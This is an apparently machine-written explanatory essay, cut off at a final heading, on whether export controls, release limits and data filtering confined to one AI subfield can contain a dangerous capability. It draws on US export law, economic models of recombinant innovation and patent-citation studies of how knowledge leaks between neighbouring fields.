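# Can restricting one AI subfield contain a dangerous capability?

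## What it means to restrict one subfield, and how knowledge can spread anyway

In January 2020 the United States began to require a licence to export software that trains neural networks to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite images. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), covered every destination except Canada. It did not cover image recognition in general, the field this software takes its methods from.

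A subfield restriction is a rule or decision that limits access to the knowledge, software or models of one narrow area of AI and leaves neighbouring areas open. A neighbouring area is one whose methods, data or tools the restricted area uses, or could use in place of its own. Governments and developers use such restrictions when one capability worries them and they do not want to hold back everything around it.

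Subfield restrictions come in three forms. An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign recipients. A release limit is a developer's decision to withhold a model, delay it, or give it only to selected users. Data filtering means removing documents on a chosen topic from a model's training data, in the hope that the model will lack the dangerous capability and be safe to release to anyone.

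All of them face the same difficulty, which is that research produces knowledge spillovers, benefits that work in one field or organisation brings to another that did not fund it. The restricted field grew partly out of such spillovers, and an outsider can draw on them too. Leakage is the part of a restriction's intended effect that is lost because the excluded party gets the capability another way. Suppose a rival would have had a capability at once without a rule, the rule was meant to delay it by five years, and the rival has it after two. Three of the five years of intended delay are lost, so leakage is 60 per cent. This figure is hard to establish in practice because nobody can observe when the rival would have had the capability without the rule.

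### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first checks whether the regulations apply. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything located in the United States, American-origin items anywhere in the world, and certain foreign products that contain controlled American parts or software or come directly from specified American technology. Many foreign products fall outside the rules for any destination if controlled American content makes up 10 per cent or less of their value, and for most destinations if it makes up 25 per cent or less.

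An item can fall within the scope of the regulations without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on other parts of the regulations, mainly the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive items. An item that is within scope but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

BIS has a faster procedure for new technologies, which it used for the satellite-image software. With the agreement of the Defense and State departments, it can put an item on a temporary list for one year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), it may then extend the listing twice, a year at a time, if the government has proposed the same control to a multilateral body such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member states coordinate their export controls. The condition makes sense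 because when only one country controls an item, suppliers elsewhere are still free to sell it.

The largest gap in the system is a deliberate exemption for published information and software, the results of fundamental research, the content of ordinary university courses and whatever appears in open patents. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the text in force in August 2026, defines "published" broadly. The definition covers journals, libraries and open conferences, as well as anything posted on a public website without restrictions on its further spread. Even an unpublished manuscript qualifies while it is with a co-author or reviewer, if the writer intends to make it public. The exemption does not cover files that a machine tool or 3D printer could use directly to make a gun, or certain encryption software. Neither exception concerns AI, but they show that regulators can exclude a single topic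 from the exemption.

The exemption is important for AI because so much of the field's work appears in open papers and public code. An export control can cover a packaged product and the unpublished know-how behind it, but not the open literature from which a competent team might build a substitute.

The regulations do cover conversation. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from the American accelerator laboratory SLAC, includes spoken exchanges, hands-on training and letting someone read the plans. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that citizens, green-card holders and people with protected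 status are exempt, and justifies the rule on the grounds that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. The definition covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. The rule is evidently meant to control understanding more than use, and in particular tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from one another and which documents do not fully convey.

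### Four routes of leakage

Someone denied a restricted technology can borrow methods from a neighbouring field. The satellite-image software trains a deep convolutional neural network, a standard design for all kinds of image recognition. An engineer who cannot get the licensed product can take a published network of this kind, collect satellite photographs and train it on them. The result may be worse, or take months to get right, but none of this requires a licence. The fields overlap enough that the lawyers Braverman and Wong (2020), in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, warned clients that the rule also covered some software for autonomous vehicles.

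Independent rediscovery happens when a second group reaches the same capability through its own work. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) gives some early examples. While OpenAI, Facebook and Microsoft were withholding the full-size versions of models they considered hazardous, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence offered Grover, a platform that could write fake news on any topic, and the start-up AI21 Labs put its own text generator online. All these groups could read the same open literature, so it is hard to tell how much of this was rediscovery rather than borrowing.

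People also carry knowledge when they change employers, move to another country or work alongside a customer. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay critical of the controls, Triolo recounts that American chipmaking firms kept staff inside Chinese chip plants until US rules on what American persons may do there forced the firms to pull them out. The rules treated the engineers themselves as a channel for knowledge, whether or not any machine crossed a border. The engineers had also been carrying knowledge back to the firms, which, Triolo points out, lost much of their view of Chinese chipmaking after the withdrawal.

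Copying or theft requires the least understanding. Someone who copies a withheld model's trained parameters can run the model, given suitable hardware, without knowing how its developer trained it. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a technology summit that America's competitors were using "increasingly sophisticated means" to acquire technology and know-how illicitly, though he named no case. The grey-market workarounds that Triolo reports for restricted American chips and chipmaking tools are similar, because the buyer gets the controlled item itself.

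What follows is mainly about borrowing from a neighbouring field. Better security can make theft harder, and rules on staff can slow the movement of people. Stricter enforcement does not prevent borrowing, because the restriction deliberately leaves the neighbouring field open. Borrowing also helps knowledge spread by the other routes. It makes rediscovery easier, and a team that already has the neighbouring skills can do more with a stolen fragment or a newly hired specialist.

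### What "contain" could mean

People who disagree about whether a control has worked are often holding it to different standards.

The strictest form of containment is permanent denial, meaning the excluded party never gets the capability. A law that exempts everything published is unlikely to achieve that for software.

Delay is a more modest aim and closer to what officials have described. In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan said that the United States had previously used a sliding scale, trying to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in certain key technologies. It would now seek as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. This goal is much more ambitious, but it is still a form of delay.

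A restriction can also raise the cost of a capability, or lower its quality, without preventing it. Sullivan gave the example of Russia, saying that technology controls had forced its military to use chips from dishwashers in its equipment. He was an official praising his own government's policy, so his claim should be treated with some caution. If he was right, Russia still had chips but had to make do with bad ones.

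Finally, a restriction might stop only weak actors, those without much money or expertise. Hagendorff argues that the harder a capability is to reproduce from the available papers, code and models, the more skill it takes, and since skill is scarce, fewer people will manage to abuse it. He arranges publication in eight grades: the idea alone, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. A developer who stops at an earlier grade shuts out more people. But Hagendorff also expected "deskilling", in which software bundles and how-to manuals reduce the knowledge a user needs, so a restriction that stops amateurs will tend to weaken over time even if nobody tries to get around it.

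A restriction can fail by one of these standards and succeed by another. Suppose a developer withholds a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A well-funded state laboratory builds an equivalent within a year, at great expense. Criminal groups with no researchers of their own wait three years, until somebody releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The decision failed to deny the capability permanently, but it raised the state's costs and kept the capability from the criminals for three years. The value of the state's one-year delay depends on how many flaws the defenders fixed in the meantime.

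Triolo cites the steady arrival of better Chinese AI models and asks what American chip controls have slowed. The models are strong evidence that the controls have failed to deny China advanced AI, but much weaker evidence that they have failed to delay it, because the models might have arrived sooner without the controls. His complaint that the government did no cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 controls is stronger, since the results can't be judged without a stated aim.

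### Where controls should fall

The best-known case for narrow controls is called "small yard, high fence," which means restricting only a few technologies, but severely. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, an October speech presenting the National Security Strategy, Sullivan (2022) said that the administration was now putting into practice an idea that had circulated in think tanks and universities for years. "Chokepoints for foundational technologies have to be inside that yard," he said. The approach is attractive because trade and research outside the yard carry on as before, and licensing officers can concentrate on a short list.

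Critics attack this position from opposite sides. In a Brookings collection of reactions to a later Sullivan speech, Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass considers narrow restrictions insufficient and wants the American economy to decouple from China's. Triolo argues that the yard did not stay small, and that it grew to include whole supply chains once officials had declared computing, biotechnology and clean energy to be matters of national security. He also doubts that officials can draw the boundary well in a fast-moving industry. The October 2022 rules treated logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced, when leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5. Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to stay under the performance limits. Officials tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia adapted again, and in April 2025 the government required licences for that design too.

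Others would control general inputs, especially chips. In practice the two positions overlap, because the yard that Sullivan described contained the most advanced chips, the tools for making them and supercomputing capability, but no single application of AI. An input control has a clear advantage against borrowing, because a team that replaces satellite-image methods with self-driving methods still needs processors to train its network. But harmless users need the same processors. According to the editors' introduction to Triolo's essay, advocates reply that advanced computing could shape future military balances, so limiting access is prudent even at a clear and mounting economic cost. For Triolo, those costs include faster Chinese investment in domestic substitutes and Beijing's April 2025 licensing regime for seven rare earth elements and magnets, which he regards as a response to the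 American controls.

Another view is that the law should target misuse rather than knowledge and tools. A survey in *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) offers some support for this. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse on a five-point scale. The averages ran from 2.7 for information retrieval and text mining to 4.3 for applications, but within each area the possible harms differed widely from task to task. If that is right, a single rule for a whole subfield would suit many of its tasks poorly. The survey had only 48 complete responses, nearly all from Europe and North America, so it is only weak evidence. *Thorny Roses* also repeats older objections to forbidding research at all: no country can enforce a ban abroad, legal definitions lag behind a fast-moving field,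 and nobody can reliably predict which advances will turn out to be harmful.

Export law already has a rule of this kind. Americans may not support the spread of weapons of mass destruction or missiles, even when the foreign product involved has too little American content to need a licence. But this approach works only if somebody can identify the misuser and act against them. That is plausible for a paying customer of an online service, but much less so for a foreign army or an anonymous person running an open-weight model at home.

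The last position is that openness serves defence better than secrecy does. Defenders need dangerous tools too. A group that wants to train a detector of machine-written news, for example, needs a generator to produce the examples. Kaffee and colleagues accept that limiting access can reduce misuse, but warn that it can also get in the way of legitimate work. Hagendorff agrees that open publication produces many innovations, but worries that it gives the same tools to a growing number of amateurs, some of them malicious. The value of openness depends heavily on the capability. A software maker can often patch a flaw within days of its disclosure, while a new weapon may have no quick remedy. The case for openness is strong if capable attackers can rebuild the restricted tool from neighbouring fields, because the restriction then mostly takes tools away from defenders who obey the rules, but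 it is much weaker if attackers cannot.

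## Models of how one field's progress depends on others

Whether an outsider can rebuild a restricted tool from neighbouring fields depends on how inventions come about. Many economists treat an invention as a new combination of existing ideas. Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth on this view in *Recombinant Growth*. He compared researchers to plant breeders, who cross old varieties to get better ones. His example was Thomas Edison, who combined thousands of materials with the rest of his lamp before he found a filament that worked.

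### Why closing one source usually slows progress without stopping it

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on Weitzman's model, gives a numerical example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent of the pairs are useful, researchers who test them all gain 49 new ideas. The larger stock offers another 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more ideas. Growth looks modest at first, but the fifth round has 1.6 million pairs to test and the sixth has 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year. From the sixth round on, there are too many pairs to test, and progress depends on the money and people available to test them. Weitzman called this the main theme of his paper.

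Suppose a restriction removes 10 of the hundred ideas available to the excluded party. The remaining 90 make 4,005 pairs, about a fifth fewer than before. But a laboratory that can run only a thousand tests will still find about ten good combinations, provided the removed ideas were no better than the rest. In this model, closing one source slows invention only a little when ideas are plentiful and somewhat more when they are scarce, but does not stop it.

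The proviso is strong, because officials close an area precisely when it offers the most direct route to something dangerous. Weitzman's model also counts useful ideas of every kind, while a restriction targets one capability. If a rival loses access to satellite-image software and makes progress in speech recognition instead, it has not got around the restriction.

On the other hand, the excluded party usually knows that the capability exists. Edison had to search for his filament. A competitor who knew which material worked could have skipped the search, and one who knew only that such a lamp was possible would still have known the search was worth funding. Refusing a licence or withholding a model does not hide the capability's existence, and may draw attention to it.

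An excluded party that takes another route will probably build something worse, but it could build something better. Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, used patent citations to measure how useful inventions were. Those that used unfamiliar components and combinations were less useful on average but more variable, which leaves room for breakthroughs as well as failures. AcaWiki's summary of the paper suggests that the most effective inventions combine familiar components in very new ways, much as an engineer might apply well-known image-recognition methods to a new problem. These findings may not apply to restrictions, because Fleming's inventors chose their unfamiliar combinations rather than being forced into them, and a frequently cited patent may have no military use.

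It is also much harder to match the best existing version of a technology than to build something that works. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, revised Weitzman's theory to account for the quality of each combination. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which quality follows a bell curve. About half of combinations are better than the mean, and one in six is more than one standard deviation better. To find one more than five standard deviations better, an inventor would have to try more than three million on average. An excluded party may therefore get a crude substitute fairly soon but remain well behind the leaders.

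How far a field falls behind depends on how well its researchers can search for useful combinations of ideas. In Jones's model, inventors can dismiss bad combinations without paying to test them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, assume that ruling out bad combinations gets harder as the number of combinations grows. They doubt that AI could ever search all the combinations in a large field, but they expect it to help researchers find knowledge that others have already produced. If they are right, AI tools will make it easier to borrow from a neighbouring field, including for people shut out by a restriction.

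### When nothing can replace the closed source

The outlook for the excluded party is worse if the product needs many components. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) examined 56,498 recipes that draw on 381 ingredients. A kitchen with a third of the ingredients could make only 597 of the recipes, or about 1 per cent. Recipes with many ingredients were the most affected, since a single missing ingredient rules out the dish. Losing two-thirds of the ingredients cuts the number of one-ingredient recipes by a factor of three, two-ingredient recipes by a factor of nine, and so on. By the same rule, losing a tenth of the ingredients would rule out about half of seven-ingredient recipes.

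The calculation exaggerates the effect of a restriction because it treats every recipe as fixed. A cook who has no butter can often use oil, but Fink and colleagues would count the dish as lost. Their study is more useful for showing that a component's value depends on what its owner already has. Cocoa is more useful than cayenne in a kitchen with few ingredients but less useful in one with many, because cayenne tends to appear in recipes with more ingredients. In the same way, a restricted component might be of little use to a beginner but very useful to a laboratory that has everything else.

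The effect of a restriction depends mainly on whether other inputs can replace the one it closes off. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a capability takes five years to develop with full access, 40 per cent of its inputs come from inside the subfield, and a restriction cuts off half of those.

If the inputs substitute freely for one another, the developer has lost 20 per cent of the total and works at 80 per cent of normal speed. Five years of work then takes 6.25 years, a delay of 1.25 years. If instead the scarcest input limits the speed of the work, the other inputs are idle part of the time and the developer works at 50 per cent of normal speed. The same restriction then causes a delay of five years, four times as long, and the work takes ten years.

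Most real cases fall in between. Economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when no replacement is possible and infinite when inputs are interchangeable. If the developer keeps a fraction x of the inputs from inside the subfield and everything from outside it, a standard formula gives its speed as (0.4xʳ + 0.6)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ. The last column below is for a restriction that cuts off all the inside inputs instead of half.

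| Elasticity (σ) | Speed after losing half | Delay after losing half | Delay after losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (free substitution) | 80% | 1.25 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 78% | 1.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 1 | 76% | 1.6 years | never finishes |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2 years | never finishes |
| 0 (scarcest input sets the pace) | 50% | 5 years | never finishes |

In this example, cutting off half the inputs delays the project by two years or less, unless the inputs are very hard to replace. Cutting off all of them has a much larger effect, and stops the project if the elasticity of substitution is 1 or below. But a complete cutoff is rarely possible, because American export law exempts whatever is already public.

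Published algorithms, like the image-recognition networks that could replace the licensed satellite software, are close to free substitution. Tacit knowledge is more likely to be a bottleneck, because a team that lacks it has to hire someone who has it or spend years on trial and error. Special data and rare equipment can also be bottlenecks. Anyone can buy satellite photographs, but photographs in which experts have marked a rare type of missile launcher are much harder to get. The usual example of rare equipment is the chipmaking machinery of the Dutch company ASML. None of these bottlenecks is permanent, because people write down what they know and rivals collect their own data.

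Economists disagree about which inputs are bottlenecks in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and several uses of computing power as candidates. Some of the studies it cites predict that a shortage of good data will hold AI back, while another argues that algorithms are becoming more data-efficient. The answer can even depend on how a researcher defines the input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two estimates of how easily researchers' labour can substitute for computing. The elasticity is 2.58 (easy substitution) when computing is measured as a total quantity, but −0.10 (effectively zero) when it is measured as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. These estimates don't show whether one subfield's knowledge can replace another's, but they are a reason not to assume that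 an apparent bottleneck is a real one.

A restriction can have a large effect when it targets a real bottleneck. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to a single link can do a lot of harm. He was writing about criminals who use AI to attack the financial system, but a government that restricts a critical input is trying to do the same kind of damage to a rival's research programme.

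### The incentive to find substitutes

In the example so far, the excluded party spends no more than it would have without the restriction. But restricting a field makes substitutes for it more valuable, which can raise spending on them.

If inputs substitute freely, the developer in the example can cancel the whole delay by acquiring a third more inputs from outside the subfield. If the scarcest input sets the pace, extra inputs from outside don't help, and the developer has to spend the money on rebuilding what the restriction cut off. Suppose this takes two years. The developer completes one year's worth of work in that time and the other four at full speed, so it finishes after six years instead of ten, and the delay shrinks from five years to one. How long a bottleneck remains effective therefore depends on how long the missing input takes to rebuild. Once the developer has its own supply,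 a second restriction on the same input will have little effect.

Russia's cutoff of gas to Germany in the summer of 2022 provides an analogy. According to Moll, Schularick and Zachmann in *The Power of Substitution*, one side in the German debate had predicted that a cutoff would cause economic collapse, while their own side expected costs that were "substantial but manageable". The economy did not collapse. *The Power of Substitution* documents that Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from other countries. Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) stresses the role of prices, which signalled that gas was scarce and rewarded people for doing without it. It also quotes the economists' conclusion that a whole economy can substitute more easily than its individual parts can. A factory that cannot run without gas may close, but its customers can buy the product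 elsewhere.

People who judge a restriction by asking whether one laboratory could manage without the restricted input may make the same mistake as those who predicted collapse. But the comparison with gas is limited, because gas is a uniform commodity with many sellers, while unpublished know-how may have only one or two holders. A laboratory that cannot buy that know-how has to invent it. Replacing a restricted input also takes resources from other work. If a rival diverts its best engineers to copying foreign software, the restriction has at least raised the rival's costs, which may have been the aim.

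In complaining about faster Chinese investment in domestic substitutes, Triolo is claiming that the incentive effect is already at work. The theory can't establish how large the effect is, or whether the rival would have made the investment anyway. Answering those questions requires studies that compare restricted with unrestricted knowledge.

### Attackers, defenders and the value of delay

A restriction that slows attackers can still do harm overall if it slows defenders more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains when publishing AI research is likely to help one side more than the other. The paper is about whether researchers should publish, but its reasoning also applies to restrictions, which withhold knowledge or tools on one topic.

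They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another, and whether those attackers could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight mainly helps highly capable groups that were close to reaching it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, and a model's trained parameters help those who cannot afford to train it.

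Open neighbouring fields change which groups can use the restricted method but not discover it themselves. They let some capable groups discover it, so the restriction no longer matters to those groups, and they teach weaker groups enough to use the method if they get hold of it. A subfield restriction should therefore matter most to groups of middling skill. A well-funded state laboratory may escape it, though Shevlane and Dafoe caution against looking only at the most capable attackers, since many others have less talent and computing power.

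For defenders, the main questions are whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the maker can usually write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. Disclosing a flaw in master-key locks did much less good, because building owners would have had to replace their locks. There is hardly any defence against nuclear weapons, and knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help people build better shelters.

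Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse exploits weaknesses that, like those of a physical lock, are harder to fix than a software flaw. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no one can patch. Detectors may help, but an attacker can train a system to evade them, and screening telephone calls would mean surveillance and false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

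They reached this conclusion when the debate was mainly about fake text and speech, and it applies poorly to AI that finds flaws in software. Defenders can use that AI to find the flaws first, and the fixes often take little work. Keeping it from everybody would waste that advantage. A limited release that gives software makers early access makes more sense, provided they can fix flaws as fast as the AI finds them.

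This is also the best argument for a restriction that only delays. Computer-security researchers often tell the maker about a flaw and wait around a month before publishing. Nobody expects the flaw to stay secret for good, but the delay gives the maker time to write a fix. The same could hold for AI. In the illustrative example, suppose defences will be ready two years after the rival would have had the capability without the restriction. A delay of 1.25 years cuts the defenders' exposure from two years to nine months. With a delay of five years, the defences are ready three years before the rival has the capability.

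The argument fails if nobody builds the defences. Defenders may not know what is coming, or may have no reason to spend money on a threat that has not arrived. A restriction that also keeps the tool from them could delay their preparations as much as it delays the attackers. Where no good defence exists, delay only postpones the harm, which can still be worthwhile but is a weaker reason to accept the drawbacks of a restriction.

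### When military and civilian uses look alike

Shevlane and Dafoe assume that someone can withhold the dangerous knowledge. Another obstacle is that governments may be unable to separate dangerous uses of a technology from harmless ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) studied this problem to explain why states manage to limit some weapons by agreement but not others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their theory to AI.

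Vaynman and Volpe describe technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy rely on the technology. When the uses look alike, inspectors need close access to detect cheating, but close access to a widely used technology also exposes military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated falls into what they call a "dead zone", in which states cannot agree on inspections that are intrusive enough to work and limited enough to accept.

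Long-range rockets show how being able to tell military from civilian technology can make arms control easier. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, in large part because Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos and looked quite different from space rockets. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but has few uses, so states have accepted inspectors in their nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe put five of their 24 technologies in the dead zone, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

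They expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well, because software that guides a weapon may look much like software that guides a delivery robot, and states will not want foreigners to examine either. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or weapon platforms, and they deliberately excluded technologies that only support or enhance weapons, as AI often does.

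Daley is more hopeful about large training clusters. They use a lot of power and need thousands of advanced chips, so outsiders can see them and monitor them to some extent. But the same cluster may serve commercial products and intelligence agencies, and records of its use could reveal much more than whether its owner broke a rule. A limit on computing, which is a general input, could also leak, because better algorithms could let a developer reach a dangerous capability without exceeding it.

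Both properties also matter for export controls, even though the theory is about agreements between states and an export control doesn't need the rival's consent or inspectors in its laboratories. A licensing officer has to judge whether software that finds houses in satellite images will also find missile launchers. If a technology is closely integrated into the civilian economy, restricting it hurts more harmless users and leaves more places to borrow the technology from.

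A restricted AI product can also look more isolated than it is. Satellite-image analysis, for example, takes its methods from image recognition in general. Vaynman and Volpe's measure doesn't capture this borrowing because it concerns how people use a technology. Since satellite-image analysis is a fairly specialised use of AI, it might seem a good candidate for control on that measure. To judge how easily an outsider could replace a restricted product, officials would need to know how much its field borrows from neighbouring fields, and patent citations are one way to measure this.

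## What patent citations show about borrowing between technologies

A patent has to cite earlier inventions that bear on whether the new one is actually new. Economists treat these citations as a record of borrowing. If a patent on satellite-image analysis cites a patent on medical scanners, they infer that knowledge passed from medical scanning to satellite imaging. A single citation proves very little, but American patents contain tens of millions of them, and the totals show roughly which technologies draw on which.

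### Turning citations into a map

The patent office sorts inventions into technology classes. A researcher counts the citations from each class to every other and puts the counts in a table, or matrix, with a row for each citing class and a column for each cited class. Dividing each entry by its row's total turns the counts into shares. If a quarter of the citations from X-ray patents go to electrical measurement patents, X-ray inventors took about a quarter of their cited knowledge from that class. Economists call the cited class "upstream" and the citing class "downstream".

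Many patents belong to several classes. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) divides each such patent equally among its classes. If a patent filed under both image analysis and navigation cites one filed under optics, image analysis and navigation each get half a citation to optics. In matrix notation, this is C = BᵀHB, where H records which patents cite which, B records each patent's share in each class, and C is the table of citations between classes.

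Large fields attract many citations just because they contain many patents. In *Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains*, Kim and Magee (2017) correct for this with an observed-to-expected citation ratio, which divides the number of citations from one field to another by the number expected if inventors cited patents at random. Suppose two fields each hold 1 per cent of all patents. Random citation would produce one citation from the first field to the second in every 10,000. If the actual number is 13 in 10,000, the ratio is 13.

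The amount of borrowing a researcher finds between technologies depends on how finely they divide them. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) uses an American scheme with 6 categories, 36 subcategories and 484 classes. Ten years after an invention, about 25 per cent of the citations to it come from outside its category, 37 per cent from outside its subcategory and 49 per cent from outside its class. More knowledge therefore crosses the boundaries of narrower areas, which is a problem for subfield restrictions because they are narrow by design. The share of citations from outside the class also grows as an invention ages, from 38 per cent after one year to about 49 per cent after ten.

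### How well neighbouring fields predict progress

If inventors build on the fields they cite, a burst of invention in one field should lead to more invention a few years later in the fields that cite it. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr tested this on 1.8 million American patents. They used citations made up to 1994 to map which fields cite which, then used the map to forecast how many patents each field would produce between 1995 and 2004.

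For each pair of fields, they calculated how often a patent in one was cited by patents in the other in each of the ten years after its invention. To forecast a field's patenting, they multiplied each rate by the number of patents the cited field had produced that many years earlier, then added up the results. The main version of the test leaves a field's own earlier patents out of its forecast, since a field can grow for years for reasons unrelated to borrowing.

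For example, the field of chemical coatings and the field of nuclear and X-ray technology produced patents at similar rates from 1975 to 1984. X-ray inventors relied heavily on electrical measurement, while coatings inventors relied about as heavily on a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies. Over the next decade, the chemical group grew much faster than electrical measurement. After 1995, coatings grew twice as fast as X-ray technology.

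The forecasts accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in patenting across the 36 subcategories. That figure overstates the importance of borrowing, because large fields tend to stay large regardless of upstream patenting. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at changes within each field, upstream patenting explained 14 per cent of the variation. Among the finer classes, a 10 per cent rise in expected patenting was associated with a rise of 3 to 4 per cent in actual patenting.

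Acemoglu and colleagues found that growth in the fields a patent class cites predicts its patenting better than growth in the fields that cite it. If a general boom had produced the pattern by lifting related fields together, the two should predict patenting about equally well. A more worrying limitation is that the results hold only if the sample keeps at least some computer and communication fields, so the spread of computing in the 1990s may account for much of what they found. AI belongs to that part of the economy, so the finding may apply to it better than to technology in general.

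The most useful result for a regulator is that growth in a class's ten most important upstream classes predicted later patenting in that class. Growth in the next ten had no clear effect, and neither did growth in all the rest. The top twenty together received 80 per cent of the citations.

This suggests that a government could identify the borrowing and perhaps close it off. It would have to extend a rule from one class to about ten more, which is a large expansion but far short of restricting all technology. Those ten would not always be obvious, because nearly half of the citations to them go to a different broad category among the patent office's six. An official who looked only under related headings would therefore miss much of the borrowing. Each of the ten also has important neighbours of its own, which an excluded party could use to try to rebuild it.

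### A growth equation with neighbours in it

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer asked a harder question, which was whether neighbours help to predict changes in a field's growth as well as its size. They used 9.8 million American patents granted between 1836 and 2017, in about 650 classes, and started from an equation for the amount of new knowledge that field i produces in a year:

new knowledge in i = θᵢ × Rᵢ^α × K₁^(βWᵢ₁) × K₂^(βWᵢ₂) × … × K_N^(βWᵢN)

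- θᵢ is the field's productivity, which allows for the fact that progress is easier in some fields than in others.
- Rᵢ is the research effort in the field, and α is the percentage increase in new knowledge from 1 per cent more effort.
- K₁ to K_N are the stocks of existing knowledge in all N fields, including field i itself.
- Wᵢⱼ is the share of field i's citations that go to field j, taken from the matrix.
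- β measures how much existing knowledge matters overall. If every stock grows by 1 per cent, new knowledge grows by about β per cent.

If each field's growth rate has settled down, the equation becomes

gᵢ = (αλᵢ + β × the sum of Wᵢⱼgⱼ over all other fields) ÷ (1 − βWᵢᵢ)

where gᵢ is the growth rate of the field's knowledge and λᵢ the growth rate of its research effort. A field therefore grows faster if its own research effort grows faster or if the fields it cites do.

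Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary fields. Research effort grows by 2 per cent a year in one and 5 per cent in the other, and α and β are both 0.5. If neither field borrows, their knowledge also grows at 2 and 5 per cent. If half of each field's citations go to the other, the rates become 2.75 and 4.25 per cent.

In the same example, suppose a restriction stops research effort in the slower field from growing. Without borrowing, the field's long-run growth would fall to zero. With borrowing, the formula gives 1.25 per cent a year, because the field still draws on its neighbour, so the restriction slows progress without stopping it. It also unintentionally slows the neighbour's growth, from 4.25 to 3.75 per cent, because the neighbour has less to borrow from the restricted field.

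Pichler and colleagues fitted the model to real patents and estimated β at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 over ten. At those values, doubling all existing knowledge would raise the output of new knowledge by 80 to 92 per cent. But the equation multiplies the stocks of knowledge together, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. With β at 0.85, losing half the knowledge of a neighbour that receives a tenth of a field's citations would slow the field by only about 6 per cent, while losing all of it would stop the field. That is hard to believe of most neighbours, and it comes from the form of the equation rather than the patent data.

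Pichler and colleagues' forecasts are better evidence. They estimated the model on patents up to 2002, predicted each class's patenting from 2003 to 2017, and compared the results with a standard statistical method that extrapolates each class's own past. Including the neighbours reduced the average error by about 20 percentage points. When they also supplied the neighbours' actual growth after 2002, which no real forecaster would have, the improvement was 28 points.

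These are averages, and the results varied a lot between classes. When the forecast used no knowledge of the future, including the neighbours improved it for 63 per cent of classes and made it significantly worse for 18 per cent. The larger gain of 28 points is also weaker evidence of borrowing than it looks, because a recession or a change in patent law could affect a class and its neighbours at the same time. When Pichler and colleagues reassigned each class's links at random a thousand times, the correlation between a class's growth and its neighbours' growth fell to around zero, which rules out one simple explanation.

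Research in neighbouring fields helps a field advance, but the field's own research usually helps more. In the one-year estimates, Pichler and colleagues found only five classes that would benefit more from additional research in another field than from additional research of their own. All five, which included hand tools and protective electrical circuits, relied heavily on medical diagnosis and surgery. A party denied access to a subfield's own knowledge would therefore usually lose its best single source, even if it could still draw on neighbouring fields.

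### Whether the neighbours stay the same

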